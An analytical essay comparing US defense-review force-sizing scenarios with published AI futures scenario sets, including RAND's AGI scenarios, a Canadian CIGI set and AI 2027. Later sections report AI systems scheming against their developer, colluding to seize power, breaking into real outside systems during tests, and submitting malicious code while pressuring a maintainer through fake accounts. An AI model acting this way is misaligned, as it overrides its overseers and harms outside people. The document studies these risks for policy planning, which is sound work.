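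To rank problems, the board needs some view of which wars to prepare for, and the policy office could still supply it with scenarios. The August order concerned requirements and did not directly settle the future of scenario work. SSA no longer exists, and the Pentagon has said little publicly about whether its analysts still follow the 2022 standards, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later reform was still working in 2026. The annual rankings may eventually show whether leaders change their priorities after a new scenario or only after a new war.

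## Force-sizing scenarios in US defense reviews

Between 1989 and 2014 the Pentagon carried out eight broad reviews of its strategy and forces, and Congress ordered four more from outside panels. Each review addressed much the same question under a different mix of leaders, budgets and threats, so they can usefully be compared. *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen 2018), a RAND study for the Air Force based on documents and interviews with former officials, found that the reviews affected budgets and weapons programs less than most people would expect.

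### Where the two wars came from

General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began the series of reviews with a plan to cut the force structure by a quarter. He called the result the Base Force to suggest that it was the smallest force the country could safely have. Les Aspin went below that level within a year of becoming defense secretary in 1993.

The two scenarios in Aspin's Bottom-Up Review were an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. Analysts estimated the forces needed to win one war, to win one while holding the enemy in the other, to win both at nearly the same time, and to win both while also running a smaller operation. Aspin chose a force that could win both. He recommended 10 active Army divisions, 13 active fighter wings and 348 ships, compared with 12, 15 and 451 in Powell's plan. Powell had testified in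 1992 that his larger force could fight two such wars only with great difficulty.

The scenarios may have made the military's job look too easy. According to *Shaping America's Future Military* (Gunzinger 2013), planners assumed that American forces would have bases near the enemy's borders, little opposition in the air, safe coastal waters and secure networks. Both scenarios shared these assumptions, so comparing them could not show what would happen if one failed.

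The budget probably affected the size of the force more than the scenarios did. As a congressman, Aspin had already argued that the post-Cold War military had to cost less, and critics saw the review as a rationale for cuts he already wanted. His supporters replied that he was looking for the strongest available case for defense spending. Both views may be right. Lower budgets required a smaller force, and planning for two wars gave Aspin a reason to limit the cuts. The public record does not show how far he would have cut without it.

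### A fixed standard and a shrinking force

By 1997 planners knew that the two-war standard did not match what the military was doing. Operations in places like Haiti and the Balkans, along with air patrols over Iraq, accounted for most of the demand on American forces. The planners considered other standards, but each would have helped some services and hurt others, so they kept the two wars and added smaller operations. The 1997 review also cut 15,000 active soldiers and 26,900 active Air Force personnel.

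Later reviews added homeland defense, counterterrorism and long campaigns against insurgents. Cohen compared these growing lists with the planned size of the Air Force. The number of fighters fell from about 1,872 in the Base Force to 1,440 in 1993 and 971 in 2014. These counts are not strictly comparable, because the first two are estimates from the number of wings and the last includes only aircraft assigned to combat units. Newer aircraft can also do more, but the growing lists should have pushed the number up if they had determined the size of the force.

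The scenarios also had little effect on how the money was divided. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments kept roughly equal shares of the budget regardless of the reviews' conclusions. The main exception came in the mid-2000s, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the Army's share.

The outside panels provide the clearest evidence that people used the standard to defend a force. The panel that Congress set up in 2010 had too few staff to model any wars, so it took Aspin's 1993 numbers as a minimum, reasoning that the world had only become more dangerous. The numbers were higher than the actual force in 2010, which pleased the members who wanted a bigger military. Another panel used them as a guide in 2014, even though, as Brookings (2016) points out, the United States had by then eliminated one of the threats behind the two-war scenarios by invading Iraq.

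### The 2010 review as the best case for influence

Pentagon planners tried harder than the panel to move away from the 1993 review. They used the Integrated Security Constructs, three sets of overlapping operations built under SSA. According to GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2010), these operations were set five to seven years in the future and included defeating regional aggressors, stabilizing a country, fighting a medium-sized insurgency and helping civil authorities after a catastrophe at home. The analysis partly accounted for the effect of other operations on readiness for a major war, since some units had to return to the United States and retrain before joining one. *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict* (Larson, Eaton and colleagues, 2018) compared the reviews of 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014 and found that only the 2010 review addressed the steady demands of smaller operations.

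The Pentagon said it used the results to decide the size and shape of the force and to inform its spending priorities. If so, the scenarios reached the fourth step of impact, a changed choice. But GAO was reporting the department's account and did not validate the analysis. The Pentagon also fully addressed only 6 of the 17 items Congress had told it to cover. Its omissions included how many forces would have to move from one theater to another, which can determine whether a second war requires a separate force.

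The timing also weakens the claim, because the biggest cuts of the period were decided before the review was fully under way. In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates decided to end production of the F-22 fighter and restructure the Army's largest modernization program. Some observers told Cohen that Gates acted early partly because he knew the review was a poor way to make such decisions. The next budget request grew faster than inflation, so no one had to use the scenarios to decide which service would lose money. The scenarios may well have shaped smaller choices.

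Even this review had gaps. Larson and colleagues found that none of the four reviews addressed the large ground forces that might be needed to eliminate an enemy's weapons of mass destruction, and that the reviews mostly did not examine the total number of troops. Their report was meant to help the Army influence later reviews, and an army would naturally notice these gaps. The gaps are still serious, because planners can't claim that a force is the right size if they have not tested other sizes.

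### Why reviews drift toward the status quo

Cohen explains the pattern with an idea that the political scientist Robert Putnam developed in 1988 to describe international economic negotiations. A negotiator needs a treaty that foreign governments will accept and politicians at home will ratify. Putnam called the treaties that meet both conditions the "win set". Similarly, the White House and Congress have to accept a defense review's implications for the total budget, while the services, military commands and civilian offices have to accept how it divides the work. An option that either group rejects will fail, however well it does in the scenarios.

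In the 2014 review, for example, Pentagon analysts suggested an active Army of 420,000 soldiers or fewer, after the 2012 guidance directed the Pentagon to stop sizing its forces for long occupations. General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, contested the assumptions behind the scenarios, including how many troops it would take to secure weapons sites and stabilize a country after a war. According to some observers, Pentagon leaders feared that he would take the dispute to Congress, and the deputy secretary backed off. The review settled on 440,000 to 450,000 soldiers even if the deepest budget cuts went ahead. Officials still disagree about how seriously anyone considered the lower figure.

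Odierno's tactics made sense because whoever sets the assumptions strongly influences the result. The services compete over the choice of scenarios for the same reason. RAND's history *Force Planning Scenarios, 1945–2016* also looks for opportunities for the Army to influence which scenarios the Pentagon selects.

Cohen adds two other reasons for continuity. Congress seldom moves money between services for purely strategic reasons, and the same people keep writing the reviews. The study's partial list includes 13 people who played important roles in at least three reviews.

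A good explanation should also account for the reviews that did change something. The table is a rough coding of Cohen's narrative.

| Review | Were budget cuts a major pressure? | Was the secretary closely involved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Yes | Yes | A new two-war standard and a smaller force |
| 1997 | Yes | No | The same standard, with cuts in every service |
| 2001 | No | Yes, at first | A new standard, but few changes to programs |
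| 2006 | No | No | More irregular warfare, but few hard choices |
| 2010 | No | Yes | Broader scenarios, after Gates had made the main cuts |
| 2012 | Yes | Yes, and so was the president | A lower aim for the second war |
| 2014 | Yes | No | The 2012 standard again, with a compromise on the Army |

The 1993 and 2012 reviews had both conditions and made the clearest changes. The 2001 review is a useful test because Donald Rumsfeld was new in office and determined to transform the military. He feared that the bureaucracy would respond to scenarios by proposing the same old programs, so he told planners to think about capabilities instead. But the bargaining continued without the scenarios, and the Crusader, a heavy artillery system that Rumsfeld considered the opposite of agile, survived the review and lasted until 2002.

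The two-level explanation doesn't easily account for the boldest reviews coming during budget cuts. Cohen argues that cuts shrink the overlap between the two games, which should leave a secretary with fewer options. But cuts probably also remove the option of changing nothing. Once nobody would pay for Powell's force, every remaining option involved a change, and Aspin cared enough to pick one. If this is right, scenarios are most likely to influence a decision when a shortage of money forces one. Seven reviews are too few to prove this, especially since Cohen judged their impact partly from participants' memories.

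### How a few scenarios become fixed

The two-level game explains why a good scenario might not affect a review, but it explains less about why scenarios become so narrow. In *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a RAND study for the Army, Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) attributed this narrowness to how planners select and develop scenarios. They judged the basic process sound but too slow and inflexible in practice.

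Planners should start with dozens of possible conflicts and reduce them to a handful, but in practice no clear criteria guide the choice. Senior leaders pick the conflicts that seem plausible and representative to them, which can simply confirm what they already believe. Before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many experts considered a ground war between major powers deeply implausible, and the Pentagon shifted its analysis and spending toward air and sea warfare.

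New operating concepts, or ways of fighting, often aren't studied in depth until someone has proved that they work, which nobody can do without that study. Planners therefore tend to keep the existing concept and measure all risks against it.

They also spend little time on what counts as winning. People who had worked on past scenarios told Mazarr and colleagues that moving a deadline by a few weeks could make a tremendous difference to the forces required. For example, if a campaign takes 60 brigade-weeks of fighting, an army needs 10 brigades to finish in six weeks but only 6 to finish in ten. A defense secretary who sees only the first figure may not realize that four brigades depend on the choice of deadline.

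For this reason, Mazarr and colleagues want more versions of each scenario, not necessarily more scenarios. They propose a small team that would constantly sketch new conflicts and ways of fighting, and analyze them quickly in more detail than a rough outline but less than a full computer model. This is close to what Davis had recommended for SSA, and they draw on his work. Their evidence comes from history and conversations with planners, and they acknowledge that no objective measure can show that one planning process is better than another. Two of the study's peer reviewers, David Ochmanek and Christine Wormuth, are also among Cohen's 13 regulars. They knew the process very well but may have been more inclined than an outsider to think it could be fixed.

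### Looking further ahead

Some groups avoided the standard scenarios by looking decades ahead. In 1997, an outside panel described four possible worlds in 2020, ranging from continued American dominance to global chaos, and emphasized terrorism and threats to the American homeland. Its report covered the range of possible threats much better than scenarios of two wars modeled on the recent past. But the panel wasn't responsible for writing a budget, its staff dispersed soon after publication, and the report got little attention.

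CSBA's *The Conflict Environment of 2016* looked about 20 years ahead in the same spirit. It was meant to challenge conventional wisdom and find hedges that would let the military change course quickly. The Army's own program, Army After Next, studied warfare to about 2025. Robert Scales, the general who led it, later served on the 2010 panel that fell back on the 1993 numbers. The panel therefore had at least one member with long experience of thinking about distant wars, but it lacked the analysts to turn such thinking into a proposed force.

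A semi-independent "red team" had more success in the 2006 review. It concentrated on enemies that could keep American forces at a distance. Cohen credits it with the ideas behind a 15 percent increase in special operations forces, a new long-range strike aircraft and more support for an unmanned naval aircraft. These ideas appeared in the team's work before the decision, which is fairly good evidence of influence. The team's largest proposed cut was a third of the short-range fighters, but all three fighter programs survived the review. The two-level game would predict this pattern of accepted additions and a rejected cut when money is not short.

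Defense reviews are poor at anticipating the events that matter most. Cohen checked 66 predictions in the reviews and outside reports from 1993 onward and rated 40 true, 12 partly true, 8 false and 6 too early to judge. Most of the predictions concerned slow trends, such as the rise of China. None anticipated the September 11 attacks, the insurgency in Iraq or Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine. The reviews also changed little after these shocks. The day after the September 11 attacks, Rumsfeld told his staff to finish the 2001 review, and an official revised the draft at home that weekend.

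Cohen concludes that small, gradual changes may be wise. If Rumsfeld had gotten the much smaller land forces he wanted, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would arguably have gone even worse. This is a good argument against designing the whole force around one vision. But planners use scenarios because they can't predict which war will come, so it is a much weaker defense of narrow scenario sets.

### From two wars to one

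More recently, critics have complained that the Pentagon plans around a single war. In the Perry World House essay, Caitlin Lee, who directs a research program at RAND, argues that planning has narrowed to a large Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan, which American forces must defeat quickly. Lee accepts that the United States should buy weapons for this war, but warns that planners will neglect a long war, a war outside the western Pacific, or attacks on American ports that stop forces from leaving. A narrow focus also helps China, which can concentrate on the same war instead of preparing for others.

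Planning for an invasion, usually defended as the worst case, prepares a military for easier wars only if those wars need less of everything. In an invented example, defeating an invasion takes 1,000 anti-ship missiles and 5 supply convoys in three weeks, while breaking a year-long blockade takes 300 missiles and 60 convoys. A military with 1,000 missiles and enough ships for 20 convoys would defeat the invasion but fail to break the blockade, even though the blockade is less violent. Mazarr and colleagues similarly point out that "stressing" scenarios test some capabilities but not others.

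Adding one long war to the set would not be enough either. Lawfare argues that several flashpoints in the region could lead to protracted fighting, and that the starting point and how the fighting escalated would affect the resources each side had left.

A better argument for the Taiwan scenario is that it forces planners to choose among programs. Brookings (2026) puts the US military budget at about $1 trillion, much of it already directed toward China, and doubts that the country can afford enough extra spending to reverse China's gains. When money is limited, a demanding scenario gives a defense secretary grounds to refuse programs that would not help in that war, much as Eisenhower's nuclear strategy did. Planners should buy first for the most dangerous war, then use the other scenarios to find cheap ways to avoid disaster elsewhere.

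The scenario's effect on what the Pentagon buys is less clear. Defense Priorities, a think tank, describes the defense of Taiwan as the "pacing scenario" for military planning, budgeting and training. But another think tank, FDD (2022), complained that the Pentagon was not urgently preparing for such a war. The Stimson Center says the Air Force uses the scenario to justify its F-35 fighters and B-21 bombers. But the Air Force was already using the 2012 guidance to support the F-35 and a new bomber, so the Taiwan scenario looks more like a new argument for these programs than the original reason for them.

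Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, an internal guidance memo made the focus explicit. It called China the "sole pacing threat", made preventing a seizure of Taiwan a top priority and told the department to accept more risk elsewhere. The January 2026 National Defense Strategy plans to leave any second war to allies, which on paper reduces the number of American forces needed but depends on the allies being strong enough. The 2012 guidance made a similar assumption, that Europe would provide security rather than need it, and two years later Russia took Crimea. Planners could test the new assumption by writing a scenario in which the allies start to lose. The public may never learn the result, because the Pentagon has kept its exact scenarios secret in the reviews since 1993.

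## AI scenario sets judged by the criteria

Unlike the Pentagon, think tanks publish their scenarios, so outsiders can check those about advanced AI against the five criteria. Three publications make a good test because their methods differ widely. RAND researchers wrote eight short scenarios about who would gain power from artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Canadian think tank and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, worked through five scenarios for 2030. A group of forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a single long story with two endings.

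### What the scenarios contain

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues wanted to broaden American policymakers' thinking about how AGI might change the balance of power. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They assume it is possible and will transform the world, but don't say when. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income.

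The team drafted scenarios from published research, discussed them with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. It sorted the final eight scenarios by how many actors develop AGI and by what happens to American power.

| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
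| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Multilateral Coalition, the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. In Cold War 2, China builds an equally good AGI and the United States loses its military edge. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is so cheap that companies, criminals and political radicals all have it. In The Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty that both powers sign and then evade. In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of AI development, and other countries fall more than a year behind. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI strengthens surveillance states while unemployment and disinformation weaken democracies. In The AGI Coup, AI systems work together to take power from people. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling permanently behind and may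 use force over Taiwan.

The Canadian set came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held with the Privy Council Office. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published the results in 2026 to draw governments' attention to security risks they had neglected. They combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control, and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, a few or one). That makes 30 combinations, from which they selected five scenarios:

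- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves after 2026, but it becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks but falls short of AGI, and one more breakthrough could change that.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or governments control rival superintelligences.
- **Hyperpower:** one company or government controls the only superintelligence.
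- **Rogue ASI:** people create a superintelligence they cannot control.

Their definition of AGI, AI that matches people at most or all relevant mental abilities, is slightly looser than RAND's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds people in those abilities.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals its model in February 2027. By March, AI can do any coding job better than OpenBrain's best engineer, and by September the newest system is willing to scheme against the company. The story then splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and people lose control. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. They wrote the story one period at a time, discarded the draft and started again, drawing on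 about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Unlike the other two sets, *AI 2027* is partly a forecast. It describes itself as a best guess and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal.

### How they score

The grades in this table are this reference's own assessment, not the authors'.

| Criterion | RAND's eight scenarios | CIGI and Privy Council Office | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
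| Plausibility | Fair: historical parallels support most of them, but nothing explains how AI would seize power | Fair: good reasons to consider fast progress, but the authors doubt the premises of three scenarios | Fair: detailed reasons for each step, but many steps must all come true |
| Internal consistency | Poor: AGI work continues in a scenario where it has supposedly halted | Fair: clear variables, but the starting year shifts | Good: the main numbers fit together and readers can check them |
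| Challenge to assumptions | Good: controls on chips fail in some scenarios and provoke China in another | Good: even a democracy's own checks and balances may fail | Good: spies steal the best model, and allies know little about it |
| Coverage | Fair: many outcomes, but no technical stall | Fair: a wide range of AI progress, but no period of stable AGI | Poor: one path until late 2027 |
| Decision relevance | Fair: the best choice changes, but readers have to work out how | Good: recommended responses differ by scenario | Fair: useful on security and on whether to slow down |

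### Sorting the future by who wins

The rows of RAND's table describe a possible cause, the number of developers, and the columns describe results. Pavel and colleagues admit that the two are "not fully independent". For example, a government that is already ahead can reduce the number of developers by restricting chip sales.

They also call centralization perhaps the most crucial factor, but their table can't support that claim, because all four results appear in both rows. Centralization might still make some results more likely. But if the effect were strong, a few of the eight boxes should have been hard to fill, and the team filled them all.

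Two scenarios also fit poorly in the row for a single leader. The AGI Coup begins with several companies racing, and a few of them dominate the market. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in using AGI, not in developing it.

Sorting the scenarios by result also causes a practical problem, because planners can see from the label who wins before they have tested a plan. The conditions that lead to each result, which the team discusses for each scenario, are better material for a test. The next table sorts the scenarios by three of these conditions.

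| Scenario | Is AGI hard or expensive to build? | Do limits on rivals' access to chips work? | Do people keep control of AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Cold War 2 | Yes | No | Unclear |
| The Wild Frontier | No | No | Only partly |
| The Corked Bottle | Yes | Unclear | In doubt |
| The New '90s | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
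| The AGI Coup | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

This version shows a gap that is hard to see in the original. In both scenarios where the United States gains, its efforts to hold back rivals succeed. The set therefore has no scenario in which chip controls fail and the country does well anyway, perhaps because it adopts AI faster. It does include a valuable warning for American officials in Mushroom Cloud Computing, where the controls work and bring on a crisis.

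The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, avoids the problem in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by sorting its scenarios by who has AGI. The paper covers four phases: both powers are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases don't determine who wins, because a power with AGI must still find tasks that AGI can do at a reasonable cost and turn that work into wealth or military strength. But to use the phases, someone must be able to tell when AGI has arrived, and CNAS concedes that this may be impossible.

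### Scenarios that their own authors doubt

Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt the premises of three of their own five scenarios. They call the premise of AI Stall "highly unrealistic" given recent progress. They are equally skeptical that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, which both Hypercompetition and Hyperpower require.

They have a reasonable defense. They include controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, and even if it worked, the result could be war or permanent tyranny. A scenario can usefully show that a plan would go badly even if its optimistic assumptions held. The stall scenario is a lower limit and isolates the effects of spreading the AI that already exists. But a minister who reads only the stories might take all five as equally credible, so anyone briefing the minister should mention these doubts.

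Pavel and colleagues support their scenarios mainly with historical parallels. They compare China's fears in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, and they compare "The Wild Frontier" to American worries in the 1960s that many countries would soon have nuclear weapons. On the scale proposed by Wiek and colleagues, most such parallels are weak evidence but enough to justify including a scenario.

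The AGI Coup has a bigger gap because it does not try to explain how a coup would happen. The team says theories of human coups may not apply to AI. That may be true, but a skeptical general would still want an explanation. The team does cite experiments in which AI systems learned goals that nobody intended, and early research on secret collusion between models. For a detailed example of AI systems colluding, it refers readers to *AI 2027*. The Canadian paper also cites *AI 2027*, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

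RAND's set also plainly contradicts itself in places. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as AGI development stopping before it succeeds and therefore having "no impact on geopolitics". But in The Corked Bottle, both powers secretly keep developing AGI, cautiously deploy the technology and watch each other for cheating. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, development doesn't stop, although the reader can guess that a war would stop it. In The New '90s, the government decides against spreading AGI widely, but large and small companies use the new data centers to develop it.

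*AI 2027* is more careful because its numbers had to agree with one another. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. China's shortage of computing power helps explain why it steals models and why its hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. The White House considers giving OpenBrain the data centers of trailing companies, which would raise its share to 50 percent. A reader who disputes one of these numbers can work out what else would change.

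The same detail makes the whole story less likely, as with the invented Baltic crisis. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he thinks working through a specific path is valuable even when that path is unlikely. In their forecasts at the time, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

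Critics have questioned both the speed and the endings of *AI 2027*. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the scenario's models before publication, thought research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention would slow AI progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, considers the race ending the only realistic one. MIRI wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If so, the scenario offers officials only one credible future.

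### Beliefs they break and futures they leave out

A set's score on challenge to assumptions depends on whose plan it is testing. For an allied government, the most uncomfortable passage in *AI 2027* may be the one about Britain. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the powerful systems that OpenBrain uses internally. Any ministry that relies on a similar agreement should check whether it covers internal use.

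Several scenarios contradict the assumption that a government's main opponents will be other states. In one version of Hypercompetition, five private companies control superintelligences, and some governments' armed forces answer to them. In The Wild Frontier, states face many small attackers at once. Rogue ASI and The AGI Coup go further by making the AI itself the opponent.

In Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a faction controlling both the army and the only superintelligence could overcome any constitution, a danger that democracies rarely consider. Few defense ministries would have come up with their suggestion that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international body controlled the AI, with rival military powers inside it checking one another.

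The sets also have important gaps. In none of RAND's eight scenarios does AI progress stall for technical reasons, since a treaty or a war causes both of the halts. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* defends treating AGI as a credible possibility on the grounds that assuming otherwise would leave the government with no ideas when it arrived. That is a good reason to write about AGI, but not to leave out a technical stall. Including one would take only one more scenario and would show which preparations would be wasted if progress stalled.

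The Canadian set goes straight from AI below human level to superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped AGI because they think that stage would be brief. *AI 2027* similarly has superintelligence arrive five months after OpenBrain announces AGI. But if chips or electricity ran short, the AGI stage might last for years, and ministries would have to make many of their most important decisions during that time.

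RAND's team also considered a future in which the United States and China both gain power over everyone else, but did not give it a separate scenario because it reasoned that one side would usually gain more. For Canada, Japan or Poland, this future could be the most important one to consider.

The RAND team looked for severe outcomes rather than full coverage, and it warns that interviewing mostly AI experts may have caused blind spots. It argues that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise say that governments could not responsibly ignore AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5 percent. Both arguments are sound, but a ministry should not treat the share of alarming scenarios in such a set as evidence of how likely disaster is, because the authors chose them for being alarming.

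*Foresight on AI* (2026), from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, adds four scenarios meant to help officials question their assumptions. Staff from that office also led two of the discussion groups at the Ottawa workshop, so Canada's two sets are not fully independent either.

### Would a defense ministry choose differently?

Suppose a ministry has to decide how quickly to put AI agents into its command and logistics networks. In AI Stall, agents are cheap and reliable and rivals are buying them, so the ministry should move fast. In Precarious Precipice, it risks both falling behind and causing failures that spread through critical systems, so it should move fast only outside those systems. The recommendation in Rogue ASI is for countries to keep isolated computers and non-digital backups so that they could survive shutting down the internet. The best choice differs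 across the scenarios, so the set is relevant to this decision.

However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list responses for one scenario at a time and never compare a single option across all five. A ministry would have to do this itself, and might find that the best compromise is to buy agents quickly but keep paying people who can do the work without them, much like Hedge in the payoff table. It would also find conflicts between the responses. For Hypercompetition, they advise governments to take control of AI companies before the companies create superintelligence, but in Hyperpower the same step could give one faction what it needs to dominate.

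Pavel and colleagues deliberately make no recommendations within their scenarios. Still, The Wild Frontier implies a need for spending on defending domestic power grids and networks, and Mushroom Cloud Computing implies a need for forces and crisis communication channels for a confrontation over Taiwan. A force planner couldn't derive much more from the scenarios, because they omit warning times, enemy forces and the length of a war.

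*AI 2027* has more of the details that planners need. In its scenario, the active part of China's theft takes under two hours, so guards who wait for an alarm will be too late, and security spending is worth far more before the theft. But because the scenario follows a single path, it can't show when that spending would be a mistake. The authors said they were not recommending anything. Since then, their organization, the AI Futures Project, has proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Officials should read the scenario with its authors' goals in mind, as they would one from a military service, though a proposal made a year later doesn't discredit it.

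Some measures may be worthwhile in every scenario. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and countering enemies' AI-enabled weapons. If they are right, a ministry can start on these measures without deciding which future to expect. It would still need contrasting scenarios to decide how much to spend and to check that the strategy works in a world like The Wild Frontier.

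### Shelf life

*AI 2027* is the easiest to check against events because it dates so many of its events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace when averaged over categories, and 75 percent when averaged over individual predictions. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further.

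Evidence from late 2026 also suggests that research automation is behind the story's timeline. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is fast progress, but reaching an AI that can do any coding job by March 2027 would require a much bigger jump.

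AI progress in mathematics has made some cautious scenarios look dated. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. By contrast, in the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, the models of 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning. Because a computer can check a proof but not a war plan, these proofs are weaker evidence about military planning.

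The Canadian set has also dated quickly. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 can complete work in well-defined fields that would take an expert hours or days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. For work of this kind, the premise came true about four years early. In one table, the stall scenario has AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025, but the scenario itself uses 2026, probably because the text was updated after the workshop. AI has already passed its 2025 level, so the table's version could now happen only if AI got worse.

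The most serious problem with the Canadian set is that it leaves out combinations in which AI is below human level and people can't control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota excluded these because they thought weaker systems would be easier to control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that the targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a separate test in which a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

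Precarious Precipice mentions accidents and agents that escape control, but assumes that control has greatly improved. A revised set should include a scenario in which capable but unreliable agents, none of them superintelligent, are in wide use. The incidents are less relevant to Rogue ASI or The AGI Coup. Anthropic judged its models reckless and found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, whereas an AI taking over a country would need long-term plans of its own.

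RAND's scenarios have lasted better, mostly because they have no dates, so no event of 2026 could show that the Cold War 2 scenario was too early or too late. But the lack of dates also makes them less useful, since a minister can't tell whether to prepare by 2028 or 2045.

### What fast change does to a review cycle

Plausibility judgments go out of date quickly when the technology moves this fast. In early 2025, a planner who wanted a scenario about AI agents breaking into outside companies would have had to rely on theory and early warning signs, the weakest kind of evidence on Wiek and colleagues' scale. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside companies several times. A ministry that had rejected the scenario as implausible would have needed to reconsider within 18 months, the time the Pentagon sometimes took to build one scenario and its data.

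Parts of a scenario also go out of date at different rates, so planners can't update it just by moving all the dates back. One of the graders wrote in a discussion on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of *AI 2027*, even though measured progress overall was behind. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind it, but a passage from the grading, quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, puts the real gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. The size of the gap matters a great deal for the story's main choice, whether to slow down, because a company with a nine-month lead could pause for half a year and still be ahead, while one with a two-month lead could not. With a narrow gap, slowing down would probably require an agreement among companies, so a ministry that only changed the dates would prepare for the wrong decision.

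A slow review cycle is a poor fit for the pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, according to which the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If AI can do a one-hour task when a ministry starts writing, at those rates it could do tasks of 6 to 23 hours after 18 months. After a four-year review cycle, it could do tasks of about 116 hours (three working weeks) at the slower rate and 4,096 hours (two working years) at the faster one. The trend may not last, but a scenario set with one fixed level of AI capability would be out of date well before the next review.

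Constant revision can also disrupt planning. The AI Futures Project published four updates or clarifications of its forecasts between December 2025 and April 2026. FutureSearch notes that the forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. A ministry that rewrote its plans each time would have reversed them within months, faster than any shipyard or training program can adjust.

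Planners would do better to keep the structure of the scenarios for several years and update the claims about AI separately. Questions such as whether chip controls work or whether one company is far ahead will remain useful for longer than any estimate of what models can do. Planners could list each claim that a scenario depends on, with a date and the evidence that would change it, and review the list every three months. They would rewrite a scenario only when one of those claims failed.

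The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* already does much of this for *AI 2027*. It gives each prediction a page with evidence on both sides and one of six statuses, such as "Ahead" or "Behind". AI agents collect new evidence every week, and a person approves each status change. A ministry could do the same with classified evidence, though it would need staff who could tell when the agents had missed something.

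## Whether AI scenarios and exercises have changed government decisions

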